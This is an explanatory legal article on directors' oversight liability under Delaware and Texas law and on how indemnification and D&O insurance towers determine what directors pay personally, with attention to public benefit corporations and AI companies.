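# Directors' liability insurance and personal exposure in board oversight suits, with application to AI companies

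## Oversight suits and the three possible payers

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which chooses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and supervises the managers who run the business. Most directors of a large public company serve part-time and learn about its dangers mainly from those managers. If a board ignores a grave danger and the company suffers a large loss, shareholders can ask a court to make the directors repay the loss. Directors who are found liable may not have to pay all of it themselves. The company or an insurer may pay, and the directors personally owe only what neither covers.

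The rules come mainly from Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated. The state's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, hears oversight suits without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals.

### Suing on the company's behalf

Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people in 2018 and 157 in 2019. Shareholders, not the victims' families, brought the suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors personally liable. They sued on behalf of Boeing, on the theory that its directors had injured the company. Aneiros and Woody use the crashes in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect* to illustrate this feature of corporate law, which surprises most outsiders.

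Lawyers call this a derivative suit. Directors owe the company a duty of care (to be diligent) and a duty of loyalty (to put its interests before their own). If a breach of either duty costs the company money, the claim belongs to the company. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, and it is unlikely to sue itself, so courts let a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, and the shareholder who sued benefits only as one of its owners. If the board injures a shareholder's own rights, for instance by refusing a dividend despite ample profits, she can sue directly and keep what she wins.

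People the company has harmed must bring their own claims, usually against the company. What the company pays them becomes part of the loss that shareholders try to recover from the directors. Harm to outsiders therefore counts in a derivative suit only to the extent that it has led to fines, settlements or lost business for the company.

Because the shareholder gains so little, the plaintiffs' lawyers are the main force behind these suits. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* explains that fiduciary duties (the duties of care and loyalty) would be ineffective without such litigation, and courts encourage it with generous fee awards. Even if they never reach trial, the suits can burden defendants heavily, mostly because questioning directors and managers under oath is disruptive.

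### The duty to monitor

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a case about employees' antitrust violations, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a system for finding wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery read that holding narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which gave oversight suits their common name, Caremark claims.

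Caremark was a health care company that paid doctors under consulting and research contracts. Some of those doctors referred government-funded patients to it, and federal law forbids payment for such referrals. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued its directors to recover that sum. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate to bring legal and business problems to the board in time. Directors use their business judgment to decide how detailed the system should be. They are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to see that a reasonable system exists.

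Allen acknowledged that this was a demanding test for liability, but argued that it probably helps shareholders as a class because it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards, while the duty still spurs them to do the job. Caremark's directors had easily met that duty, since the company had an internal audit plan, a regularly revised guide to contracts with doctors and an ethics hotline. The parties had already agreed to settle, and Allen approved terms that required no payment from any director. The company promised changes to its compliance practices, including a new board committee, and the shareholders' lawyers received $816,000 in fees plus $53,000 in expenses.

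The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard ten years later, in a case about a bank. AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, some of them connected with a Ponzi scheme. As Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out the test, directors can fail in two ways:

- they put no reporting system or controls in place at all; or
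- they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so do not learn of risks that need their attention.

Suits over ignored warnings, or "red flags", belong under the second heading. In both situations the plaintiff must show bad faith, which for oversight means that the directors consciously disregarded a known duty. Gross negligence is not enough. A director who misreads a safety report, or who trusts a manager she should have doubted, has been careless, but she acts in bad faith if she knows the board ought to be supervising safety and does nothing about it.

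Holland also classed bad-faith oversight as a breach of loyalty, where Allen had discussed it as a breach of care. This matters financially because most large companies' charters contain an exculpation clause, which removes directors' liability in damages for carelessness but cannot remove it for disloyalty or bad faith. The business judgment rule, the presumption by which courts decline to second-guess directors' decisions, does not help either. Deeken, writing for the law firm Akin Gump about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, points out that the rule applies only to the duty of care. Oversight claims are very hard to win, but a director who loses one has neither of these usual protections.

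AmSouth's directors were far from that point. A consultant's report, which the plaintiffs had incorporated into their complaint, described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, annual presentations to the board and quarterly review by a board committee. The system had failed to catch the scheme, but it existed and the board used it. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit, and Holland wrote that the plaintiffs were trying to equate a bad outcome with bad faith.

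In 2019 the same court considered a case about a board that had nothing of the kind. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people in 2015. The company recalled every product, closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and, short of cash, accepted an investment that diluted existing shareholders. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, yet the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to pass on safety reports.

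The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants, employees had safety manuals and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine was unpersuaded, because following routine regulations showed what management did, not whether the board monitored food safety, and managers discuss operations at almost every board meeting of any company. For a business that sells only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. The court let the suit go forward.

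*Marchand* revived interest in oversight suits, but its requirements are modest. A board that assigns oversight of the company's central risk to a committee, receives regular reports on it and records the discussion will usually defeat a claim that it had no oversight system. Plaintiffs must then prove that the board knowingly ignored problems reported through that system.

### Why courts dismiss most oversight suits early

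A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first ask the board to bring the claim, unless the directors could not consider the request impartially. Plaintiffs in oversight cases usually skip the request and argue that at least half the board faces a substantial likelihood of personal liability. If the charter has an exculpation clause, that liability must be for bad faith. This makes oversight suits hard to bring, because the plaintiff must allege specific facts about what the directors knew and disregarded before being able to question witnesses or compel the other side to hand over its files.

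The main tool at this stage is a shareholder's statutory right to inspect corporate books and records. Shareholders use it to obtain minutes and board papers, which in most companies show at least some attention to the main risks. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose because they must concede that the board had a relevant committee, a schedule of reports or outside auditors. He cited claims against the directors of General Motors and Citigroup, which were dismissed even though General Motors customers had died and Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

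Boeing is the most recent large example. In January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of one of its aircraft in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and a federal audit later identified 97 alleged breaches of regulations. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) told companies in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that pleading bad faith remains difficult even after events that make headlines.

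Two Boeing board committees followed aircraft safety, and managers gave an update on it at every board meeting. According to Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the court held that this met the directors' baseline duty even if their efforts brought no meaningful improvement. Repeated reports of manufacturing problems could simply show that the reporting worked. A warning counted as a red flag only if it reached the directors, called for action so clearly that ignoring it would imply conscious disregard, and concerned misconduct similar to whatever caused the eventual harm.

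Yim and colleagues read the decision as a possible return to the court's earlier, stricter approach, after several years in which it allowed more oversight claims to proceed. In a 2025 case, a claim survived against Regions Bank directors who had taken a year and a half to end an unlawful practice, apparently so they could find other revenue first. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that claims over regulatory failures at the drug company Teligent, some of them against officers, also survived. A suit based on sexual misconduct followed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

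A large financial loss does not by itself establish an oversight failure. In a 2026 case against the directors of B. Riley Financial, described in Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, the court refused to treat a failed investment as an oversight failure and held that the duty concerns compliance inside the company, not detecting other people's misconduct. How judges would apply these rules to artificial intelligence was still unsettled in May 2026, when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

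Surviving dismissal only allows a claim to proceed. The first oversight claim to reach trial in the Court of Chancery was *Marchand*, in February 2026, almost thirty years after *Caremark*. In April, just after the trial ended, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about how the board monitored safety.

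### Company, insurer, director

Almost all other oversight suits end in dismissal or settlement, and when they settle for money, an insurer usually pays. Companies buy directors' and officers' liability insurance, or D&O insurance, for the people who run them. It covers their legal defence, and settlements and judgments in suits over how they did their jobs. Most policies also reimburse the company for what it spends on its directors' behalf, and protect the company itself against some shareholder claims. Nearly every public company has a D&O policy, because few people with savings to lose would take a part-time board seat without one.

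A director who is sued owes whatever the company, and then the insurer, does not pay. The company normally promises to indemnify its directors, that is, to bear their legal costs and liabilities. The law limits that promise in derivative suits, where the company would be paying damages to itself, and an insolvent company cannot keep the promise at all. The insurer may owe the money that the company cannot pay, if the policy covers the claim and its limit is high enough.

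This is why a director's nominal liability (the amount she owes under a judgment or settlement) can differ greatly from her out-of-pocket payment (the amount she pays herself and does not recover from anyone). Suppose a court orders a board to pay $100 million, the company is not allowed to contribute, and the insurers pay $60 million. The directors' nominal liability is $100 million, of which they together still owe $40 million. If they had instead settled for $60 million before judgment and the insurers had paid all of it, their nominal liability would have been $60 million and their out-of-pocket payment zero.

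Blue Bell's directors lacked the usual second payer, an insurer. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that two insurers owed the company nothing for the outbreak, which left it to bear a $60 million shareholder settlement alone, according to Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022). That settlement, reached in a related suit in 2020, did not end *Marchand*, as a Delaware judge confirmed in a ruling covered by Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). Other companies' insurers have paid to settle such claims, and Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) treats the trial as a lesson in the risks of inadequate insurance. The first oversight suit to be tried had no insurer ready to settle it, which suggests that insurance keeps such suits from trial, though one case cannot prove it.

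Personal deterrence here means the effect that expecting to pay out of pocket has on a director's conduct. It depends on how likely such a payment is and how large it would be. It excludes damage to reputation, lost board seats and months spent with lawyers, which may also discipline directors. Bad faith requires knowledge, so the threat of liability applies to directors who know they are neglecting a duty and could still change course. Allen expected the duty to motivate them, but it can do so financially only if they believe they might have to pay part of the bill themselves.

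## What the company may pay for its directors

Delaware's corporate statute limits how much a company can pay toward a director's legal costs and liability. A lawyer advising a director would first check the charter, since she owes no damages on a claim that it rules out, and then work out what the company may reimburse, whether it will pay for her defence during the case, and what insurance it may buy. Most of the answers depend on whether she acted in good faith and whether the damages would go to the company or to someone else.

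### Liability that the charter removes

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* for selling their company for cash through a single-bidder process the court thought inadequate. Commentators said the decision was worsening a crisis in D&O insurance, in which premiums rose sharply and some insurers left the market. *Marino v. Patriot Rail Company LLC* (Laster, 2016), a Court of Chancery opinion, recounts that Delaware's corporate lawyers feared companies could no longer attract qualified directors, and that in 1986 the legislature passed a package of reforms that included exculpation.

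Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company's charter eliminate or limit directors' liability in damages for breach of fiduciary duty, but only for conduct after the clause takes effect. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith, so it does not protect directors from oversight liability. It also cannot cover intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits or unlawful dividends. It does not protect a director against claims by regulators or customers, or by investors under federal securities law, because it covers only what she owes the company and its shareholders for breach of fiduciary duty.

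In 2022 Delaware extended exculpation to senior officers, but not in suits by the company or on its behalf. Suppose a chief executive carelessly shelves a safety report, and the outside directors carelessly fail to ask about it. If the charter has the fullest clause the law allows, a derivative suit can recover damages for carelessness from the chief executive, as an officer, but not from the outside directors.

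### Outsiders' suits and derivative suits

If the charter does not dispose of the claim, the company may still be able to indemnify the director under section 145 of the Delaware Code. Section 145(a) covers suits by outsiders, such as customers and regulators, and by investors who sue over their own losses. In these suits, the company may pay a director's legal expenses, judgments, fines and settlements if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. Losing or settling does not by itself create a presumption that she failed this test.

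Section 145(b), which covers derivative suits, has the same good-faith test but mentions only the expenses of defending or settling the case. It omits the judgments and settlement payments listed in Section 145(a), and lawyers treat the omission as a prohibition. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* says that the company has no power to pay judgments in derivative suits. Lockwood and Bookout (2018), of the law firm Skadden, say that a company cannot indemnify directors for derivative settlements either. They cite a 1996 footnote in which the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed the view that such payments would be "circular since the corporation would simply be paying itself".

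Suppose directors settle a derivative suit by agreeing to pay the company $50 million, and the company then reimburses them, so the money ends up where it started. If the shareholders' lawyers take a $10 million fee from the recovery, the company is $10 million poorer than if nobody had sued, and the directors have paid nothing.

If a court finds a director liable to the company, the company may not cover even her expenses on that claim unless the court decides that she is fairly entitled to them.

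Companies have tried to promise directors broader indemnification. Section 145(f) allows directors to have other rights under a bylaw or contract, and in *Waltuch v. Conticommodity Services* (1996), a former executive argued that such rights exempted him from the good-faith condition. The federal appeals court in New York rejected that argument. According to Lockwood and Bookout, a company must pay the expenses of a director who wins, may never indemnify one whom a court has found to have acted in bad faith, and has wide discretion in between.

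Under section 145(c), a director is entitled to her expenses if she succeeds "on the merits or otherwise", so she does not have to win at trial. Courts generally look only at whether she avoided an adverse result, but a settlement can complicate this. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Indemnification to Director After Examining Settlement Agreement* describes a 2022 case in which one agreement ended both the derivative claims against a director and claims he had brought in France. The court considered the agreement as a whole, decided he had not succeeded in the derivative suit, and denied him indemnification.

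If a serving director has neither won nor lost her case, section 145(d) lets directors who are not parties to the suit, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers or the shareholders decide whether she met the good-faith test. If the plaintiffs have sued the whole board, only the lawyers or the shareholders can decide.

### Defence costs and the promise to repay

A director may be unable to afford lawyers if the company reimburses her only after the case ends, so Section 145(e) allows the company to advance her legal expenses. A serving director must promise to repay the money if she is ultimately found not to be entitled to indemnification, but she need not provide security unless the company requires it. Advancement is optional under the statute, but a company can make it mandatory in its charter, its bylaws or a contract.

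A company's promise to advance expenses can still bind it after a director leaves, as it did in *Marino*. Patriot Rail, a freight railway company, had promised in its charter to advance its directors' and officers' expenses as far as the law allowed. Gary Marino, its chairman and chief executive, left when a buyer acquired the company in 2012. A business rival later won more than $50 million in damages from Patriot Rail and tried to make Marino personally liable for the judgment. The company refused to pay his lawyers because he no longer held office. Laster ruled against the company, holding that Marino had earned the right to advancement by serving and that the right still covered claims about what he had done in office.

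Laster relied partly on a 2009 amendment to the statute. A company called Troy had deleted the word "former" from its bylaw on directors' expenses and then sued a director who had resigned. A court allowed Troy to withhold his legal costs, and the legislature reversed the rule the following year. Companies now cannot withdraw a director's right to have such costs covered after the disputed conduct has taken place, unless the original promise allowed for that. This protection would matter after a disaster, when new directors may be reluctant to pay for their predecessors' defence.

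The promise to repay is enforceable. In *InterMune v. Harkonen*, the Delaware courts held that a former executive had to repay the company for the legal expenses of contesting his wire fraud conviction. A director who settles an oversight suit, however, normally does so without any finding of bad faith, so she will probably never have to return the money.

### Insurance, including insurance from a company's own insurer

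Section 145(g) lets the company buy insurance against any liability that directors incur in that role, "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify" them. The circularity objection has much less force here because when an outside insurer pays a derivative settlement, the company receives new money, even though it paid the premiums. The Delaware Supreme Court also relied on this wording when it held that fraud is insurable (*Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

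A company can also own its insurer, known as a captive. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 203* (2022) amended section 145 so that insurance from a captive counts too, subject to three limits:

- The policy must exclude illegal personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law, once a final judgment in the underlying case has established them. The exclusion does not apply where the company could indemnify the person anyway, and one director's conduct does not count against another.
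- An independent claims administrator, or one of the groups that can approve indemnification, must decide whether to pay a claim against a current director or officer.
- If the captive is to pay towards ending a derivative suit, and the law requires notice of the settlement to shareholders, the notice must disclose the proposed payment.

Captive insurance allows much of the circular payment that section 145(b) prevents. A company can put money into its captive, and the captive can pay for a derivative settlement that the company could not pay for directly. The required exclusion would not stop this, because it applies only after a final judgment, which a settlement avoids. A board can therefore use the company's money to protect its members from an oversight settlement if it has a licensed captive with enough funds and is prepared to tell shareholders.

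### Who may pay for which claim

The table shows how these rules apply to a director facing three kinds of claim if the charter has the broadest exculpation clause the law allows. Shareholders bring the first two claims derivatively, and investors bring the third for their own losses.

| Claim | Can the charter remove liability? | May the company pay? | May an insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless decision | Yes | Defence costs, but not a settlement or judgment | Yes |
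| Bad-faith oversight failure | No | Defence costs, repayable if she proves not to be entitled to them; not a settlement or judgment | Yes, subject to the policy's conduct exclusion |
| Securities fraud | No | Defence costs, settlement and judgment, if she acted in good faith | Yes, subject to the policy's conduct exclusion |

The company can pay more for a director accused of deceiving investors than for one accused of ignoring a danger. Investors keep what they win in a securities suit, so the company's payment does not come back to it, and a settlement does not establish that the director acted in bad faith. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission regards indemnification for liabilities under the Securities Act of 1933, which governs share offerings, as against public policy.

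Once an oversight claim survives dismissal, the exculpation clause no longer blocks it. The company can pay the directors' lawyers for years but cannot directly contribute to a cash settlement, even if the directors did nothing wrong and would win at trial. It can offer governance reforms and pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, as in the Caremark settlement, but plaintiffs with a strong case have little reason to accept those terms.

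Without insurance, the directors would have to go to trial or settle with their own savings, and few part-time directors could afford to settle a large case. Lockwood and Bookout wrote in 2018 that derivative settlements of $50 million had once been rare, and that settlements in the hundreds of millions had multiplied over the previous five years. Whether a case that large can settle for money depends mainly on the insurer.

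### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to one or more specific public benefits. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must balance those benefits, the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The rest of section 365 mostly protects directors from the additional claims this duty might seem to invite.

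Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit or whom the company might harm, so those people cannot sue them for failing to balance. A balancing decision also satisfies the directors' duties to shareholders and the company if it is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of exculpation or indemnification unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

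*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) discusses a July 2026 case in which the Court of Chancery applied this protection. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue that allowed two lenders to raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors had taken outside advice and looked for alternatives. Shareholders argued that the committee had not searched the market well enough, but they conceded that its members were disinterested and did not challenge how they had balanced the other interests. The court dismissed the suit under section 365(b).

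Section 367 also requires shareholders who sue over a failure to balance to own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $100 billion, a stock exchange listing would therefore cut the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million.

These provisions do not remove the oversight duty, because section 361 keeps the rest of Delaware corporate law in force. Section 365(b) protects informed decisions, and a board that never set up a reporting system has not made an informed decision. The minimum stake required to sue applies only to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. The case would be harder if a board studied a danger, weighed it against the public benefit and the shareholders' interests, and knowingly went ahead. Its members could argue that section 365(b) protects that kind of decision.

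### Texas

SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) identifies the rocket and AI company as a Texas corporation. Texas law distinguishes mainly between directors whom a court has found liable and those whom it has not, while Delaware law distinguishes between outsiders' suits and derivative suits. This is the most important difference between the two states' laws for settlements.

A Texas company may indemnify a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her official conduct was in the company's best interests, according to Public.Law's *Permissive Indemnification*. The company can pay for judgments and reasonable expenses. If she is liable to the company, Justia's *General Scope of Permissive Indemnification* (2021) limits the payment to her reasonable expenses. If she is liable for disloyalty or bad faith, she can receive nothing. But under the definition in FindLaw's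 *General Scope of Permissive Indemnification*, these limits apply only after a court order has established her liability and no appeal remains.

Because a settlement is not such an order, this wording apparently allows a Texas company to reimburse its directors for settling a derivative suit if whoever makes the decision concludes that they acted in good faith. SpaceX's directors may therefore depend less on insurers than directors of a Delaware company would. They are also less likely to face a derivative suit, because Texas allows companies to bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from bringing one, and SpaceX has done so.

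## What the insurance policy pays and up to what limit

A large company buys D&O insurance from several insurers, and its directors share much of the cover with the company. By the time an oversight suit settles, the amount still available to directors can be far below the total limit.

### Sides A, B and C

Most D&O policies combine three kinds of cover, known as sides:

- Side A covers directors and officers when the company does not pay for them, whether because the law forbids it, the company is insolvent or it simply refuses.
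- Side B reimburses the company for what it pays on their behalf.
- Side C covers the company itself, usually only against claims about its shares.

Suppose investors sue a company and its directors for hiding a safety problem. The company pays everyone's lawyers and the settlement, then recovers the directors' share under Side B and its own share under Side C. In a derivative suit, Side B usually covers the directors' legal costs, but Side A covers a cash settlement.

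Under Sides B and C, the company pays the first part of each claim, called the retention. Side A normally has no retention, since a director would have to pay it herself. Arch Insurance's *Arch Essential D&O Executive and Organization Liability Policy*, a standard form from 2012, requires the insurer to pay a director if the company can indemnify her but refuses, or does not respond to her request within 60 days. The insurer can then recover the retention from the company.

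Arch's policy has one limit for all three sides, and defence costs count towards it. If the limit is $20 million and defence costs exceed the retention by $5 million, $15 million remains for a settlement.

### Which year's policy applies

D&O insurance is "claims-made", which means a policy covers claims first made while it is in force, even if the conduct took place years earlier. An oversight suit filed in 2027 over warnings the board ignored in 2024 would normally fall under the 2027 policy.

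Related claims are an exception. If investors sue in 2026 and a derivative suit over the same facts follows in 2027, under Arch's wording both count as one claim made in 2026. The company bears only one retention, but both suits draw on the 2026 limit, and the 2027 policy pays nothing toward either.

A company can also report a problem before anyone sues, which ties later suits over it to the current policy. Forte Biosciences, for example, notified its insurer of a dispute with an activist investor who had threatened a derivative suit. A lawsuit came in the next policy period. According to the broker Alliant, a Delaware court ruled in January 2026 that the lawsuit was close enough to the reported dispute to fall under the earlier policy.

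### How other claims use up a shared tower

Few insurers want to bear a very large loss alone, so companies stack policies into a tower. The primary insurer pays first, once the loss exceeds the retention. When its limit runs out, the first excess insurer pays, and so on up the tower. First Brands, an auto parts maker that went bankrupt in September 2025, had a $100 million tower combining all three sides and a second $100 million tower of Side A cover above it. Each tower had ten insurers providing $10 million apiece, as Dyson (2026) reported for S&P Global.

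In a combined tower, the directors share the limit with the company. This matters most when one event leads to both a securities suit and a derivative suit. According to Cornerstone Research's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (2026), about half of securities class actions have a parallel derivative claim, and many of those claims are filed after the securities suit. If the securities suit also settles first, the settlement may use up most of the shared limit.

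Chubb's *Sample Side A Claim Payments* (2020) describes an industrial company whose $220 million securities settlement exhausted its combined cover. A separate Side A insurer paid $15 million to settle the derivative suit over the same accounting problems. Chubb sells Side A cover and lists only claims that insurers paid, so its examples cannot show how often directors lack enough cover.

Many policies have a priority-of-payments clause, which puts individuals ahead of the company. Under Arch's version, if covered losses exceed what remains of the limit, the insurer pays the Side A losses first. This helps only when the losses are due at the same time. Otherwise Arch may pay claims as they come, without reserving anything for later ones, so a securities settlement in March can use up money that the directors need in October.

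The board can prevent this if it acts early enough. Arch's clause lets the company, with the board's authority, tell the insurer to delay payments under Sides B and C so that the money stays available for directors' claims under Side A.

### Dedicated Side A cover

A company can also buy policies that cover only its directors and officers, not its own losses. These usually sit on top of the combined tower. Many include "difference in conditions" (DIC) terms, which make their coverage broader than that of the policies below and sometimes require the insurer to "drop down" and pay before those policies have run out.

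AIG's *D&O Guardian "Side A" Excess and Difference-in-Conditions (DIC) Insurance*, a form governed by English law, lists eight events that trigger this. The main ones are that:

- the company fails or refuses to pay a director's loss within the retention;
- a lower insurer refuses in writing, or does not pay within 60 days of a request;
- a lower insurer tries to cancel its policy, becomes insolvent or does not owe the money under its own terms; or
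- insolvency proceedings prevent the company from paying.

AIG does not apply the lower policies' exclusions. It keeps only a conduct exclusion, for deliberate dishonesty and illegal profit, and it gives up any right to rescind the policy. Once claims have exhausted the limit, AIG restores it, but only for claims with a different cause, so a second suit over the same disaster would get nothing from it.

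Chubb describes a solar energy company that sued its own former directors over a large business deal. The insurers in the combined tower refused to pay because their policies excluded claims by the company against its directors. The Side A insurers paid $50 million in their place to settle the case.

An insurer that drops down can try to recover its money from the insurer that refused. Gillon and Gold, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, wrote in 2017 that this gives the Side A insurer a strong incentive to press the lower insurer to pay. They also warned that the trigger can be hard to use. A lower insurer may reserve the right to object to a settlement without refusing to pay, and 60 days is a long wait during negotiations.

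Side A money can still reach the company through a derivative settlement. In another of Chubb's examples, Side A insurers paid $26 million to settle a derivative suit over dangerous chemicals in a company's wood flooring. The company put the money towards its $36 million settlement with investors, which Side A does not cover directly.

### When the company becomes insolvent

In bankruptcy, a trustee or creditors' committee typically takes over the company's claims against its directors, and any recovery goes to creditors. The company usually cannot pay the directors' defence costs, so these fall under Side A instead of Side B. Insurers can usually pay them from the first dollar under dedicated Side A policies, according to Lockton's *Recent bankruptcy court rulings highlight the importance of D&O insurance policy language*.

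Insurance Journal's *Directors and Officers Insurance Policy Proceeds as Estate Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that a bankruptcy trustee may argue that the insurance money belongs to the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets held for creditors, while suing the directors to obtain the same money as damages. Every dollar the directors spend on lawyers reduces what the trustee can collect.

American bankruptcy law automatically freezes the estate's assets, so directors may need a judge's permission to use the insurance. Courts largely agree that Side A money does not belong to the estate, since the company has no right to receive it, but they disagree about combined policies. In an influential 2004 ruling on Allied Digital Technologies, a Delaware bankruptcy court considered whether paying the directors would reduce what the estate could otherwise have received.

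In January 2026, Judge Christopher Lopez let First Brands' former directors and officers use the Side A tower but left the combined tower frozen because the company had an interest in its proceeds. The Side A policies had a drop-down clause, so the directors could claim on them without first exhausting the frozen tower. Salls (2026) reported in *Judge Lopez Denies Confirmation of FBG Debtors' Plan* that in August Lopez rejected a proposed sale of the estate's legal claims and said he would convert the case to a liquidation.

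Three months before the First Brands ruling, the same court had let insurers pay executives' defence costs from a combined policy at Mountain Express Oil. Lockton says the rulings differed because there was no covered claim against Mountain Express itself. A priority-of-payments clause can also lead a court to allow such payments. In 2023 a New York court let directors of Silicon Valley Bank be paid first from a combined policy, even though their legal costs might exhaust its limit, because the policy's priority clause put the bankrupt parent company last.

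### A $300 million programme after a disaster

In a hypothetical example, a company has $150 million of shared cover above a $10 million retention, and another $150 million of Side A cover on top. A disaster leads to a securities suit and a derivative suit, which the insurers treat as one claim. The company pays the first $10 million of the $40 million in defence costs, and the insurers pay the rest. The securities suit then settles for $100 million, which leaves $20 million of shared cover.

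The directors can settle the derivative suit with this $20 million and the full $150 million of Side A cover, a total of $170 million. They would pay nothing themselves toward a $160 million settlement, but a $200 million settlement would leave them $30 million short, or $3 million each if ten directors share it equally.

The board could have changed that result by telling the insurers, before they paid the investors, to hold back $30 million under a clause like Arch's. The company would then have paid that $30 million of the securities settlement itself, and the directors' cover would have been enough for the full $200 million derivative settlement. In effect, the directors would have moved their own loss to the company.

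The table shows what happens to the same claims under other arrangements. In the last two rows, the company is insolvent and a trustee has replaced the shareholders as the plaintiff.

| Insurance | Company pays | Cover left for the derivative or trustee's settlement | Shortfall at $160m | Shortfall at $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150m shared and $150m Side A | $10m | $170m | None | $30m |
| $150m Side A only | $140m | $150m | $10m | $50m |
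| $300m Side A only | $140m | $300m | None | None |
| $150m shared and $150m Side A, company insolvent | Nothing | $160m | None | $40m |
| The same, with the shared tower frozen | Nothing | $10m | $150m | $190m |

A company that buys only Side A must pay the defence costs and the securities settlement itself. Foley & Lardner's *D&O Insurance* notes that without Side C, no insurer pays the company's own share of a claim. But the directors have the whole limit to themselves as long as the company stays solvent. If the company already has $150 million of Side A, another $150 million of Side A gives them $150 million more for the derivative settlement, whereas $150 million of shared cover gives them only $20 million more.

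At $200 million, insolvency increases the shortfall by $10 million, because the company no longer pays the retention, so its insurers cover all the defence costs. If the shared tower is frozen as well, the directors' lawyers and the investors use up $140 million of the Side A cover, and only $10 million remains for the trustee. This is a worst case, because a trustee who hopes to collect from the shared insurers has good reason to ask the court to release their money for a settlement.

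### How companies choose a limit and what they pay

Most public companies buy much less than $300 million of coverage. The Baldwin Group's *2026 Directors & Officers Benchmarking Report* (2026), produced with Nasdaq, covers more than 250 public companies. Their average total limit was $66 million and the median was $35 million. The previous year's average was $33 million and the median was $25 million, but the increase came from having more large companies in the survey. Among companies worth $250 million to $500 million, the median limit was $25 million and the average retention was about $1.5 million.

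Some very large companies have far more coverage. Chubb lists a $240 million Side A payment over claims that a bank's directors had consciously disregarded its employees' cross-selling practices.

Companies commonly set their limits by looking at what similar companies buy. The Baldwin report recommends this approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *D&O Insurance Market Shows Signs of Stabilization*. The report's previous edition suggested that some companies were buying significantly more coverage than they needed, according to ProgramBusiness' *Benchmark Report Raises Questions About Potential Over-Insurance in D&O Policies* (2025).

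That may be true for ordinary claims. The median securities settlement was $17 million in 2025, up 21% on the year before, according to Allianz figures in PropertyCasualty360's *D&O Insurance Market Conditions in 2026* (2026). But *The Top 10 Largest North American Securities Class Action Settlements of 2025* (Grunewald, 2026) lists $433.5 million for Alibaba and $362.5 million for General Electric, either of which would exceed the entire programme in the example. A company that copies its peers' limits is insured for the losses those peers expect and has little protection against a rare disaster.

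In 2024, the companies in Baldwin's survey paid an average of $277,985 for $5 million of coverage, or about 5.6 cents per dollar. In a podcast from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), Matthew Kerman said that many clients were using savings from lower premiums to buy higher limits.

Those savings may be ending. The broker Aon (2026) reported that the average cost of $1 million of cover rose 10.7% in the year to the first quarter. In the second quarter it was 1.9% lower than a year earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Primary D&O Pricing Firms Up at Midyear* (2026), but these averages also depend on which companies renew. Among primary policies (the first layer of cover) that kept the same limit and deductible, prices rose 0.6%, the first increase after 16 quarters. About 98% of primary policies renewed with the same limit.

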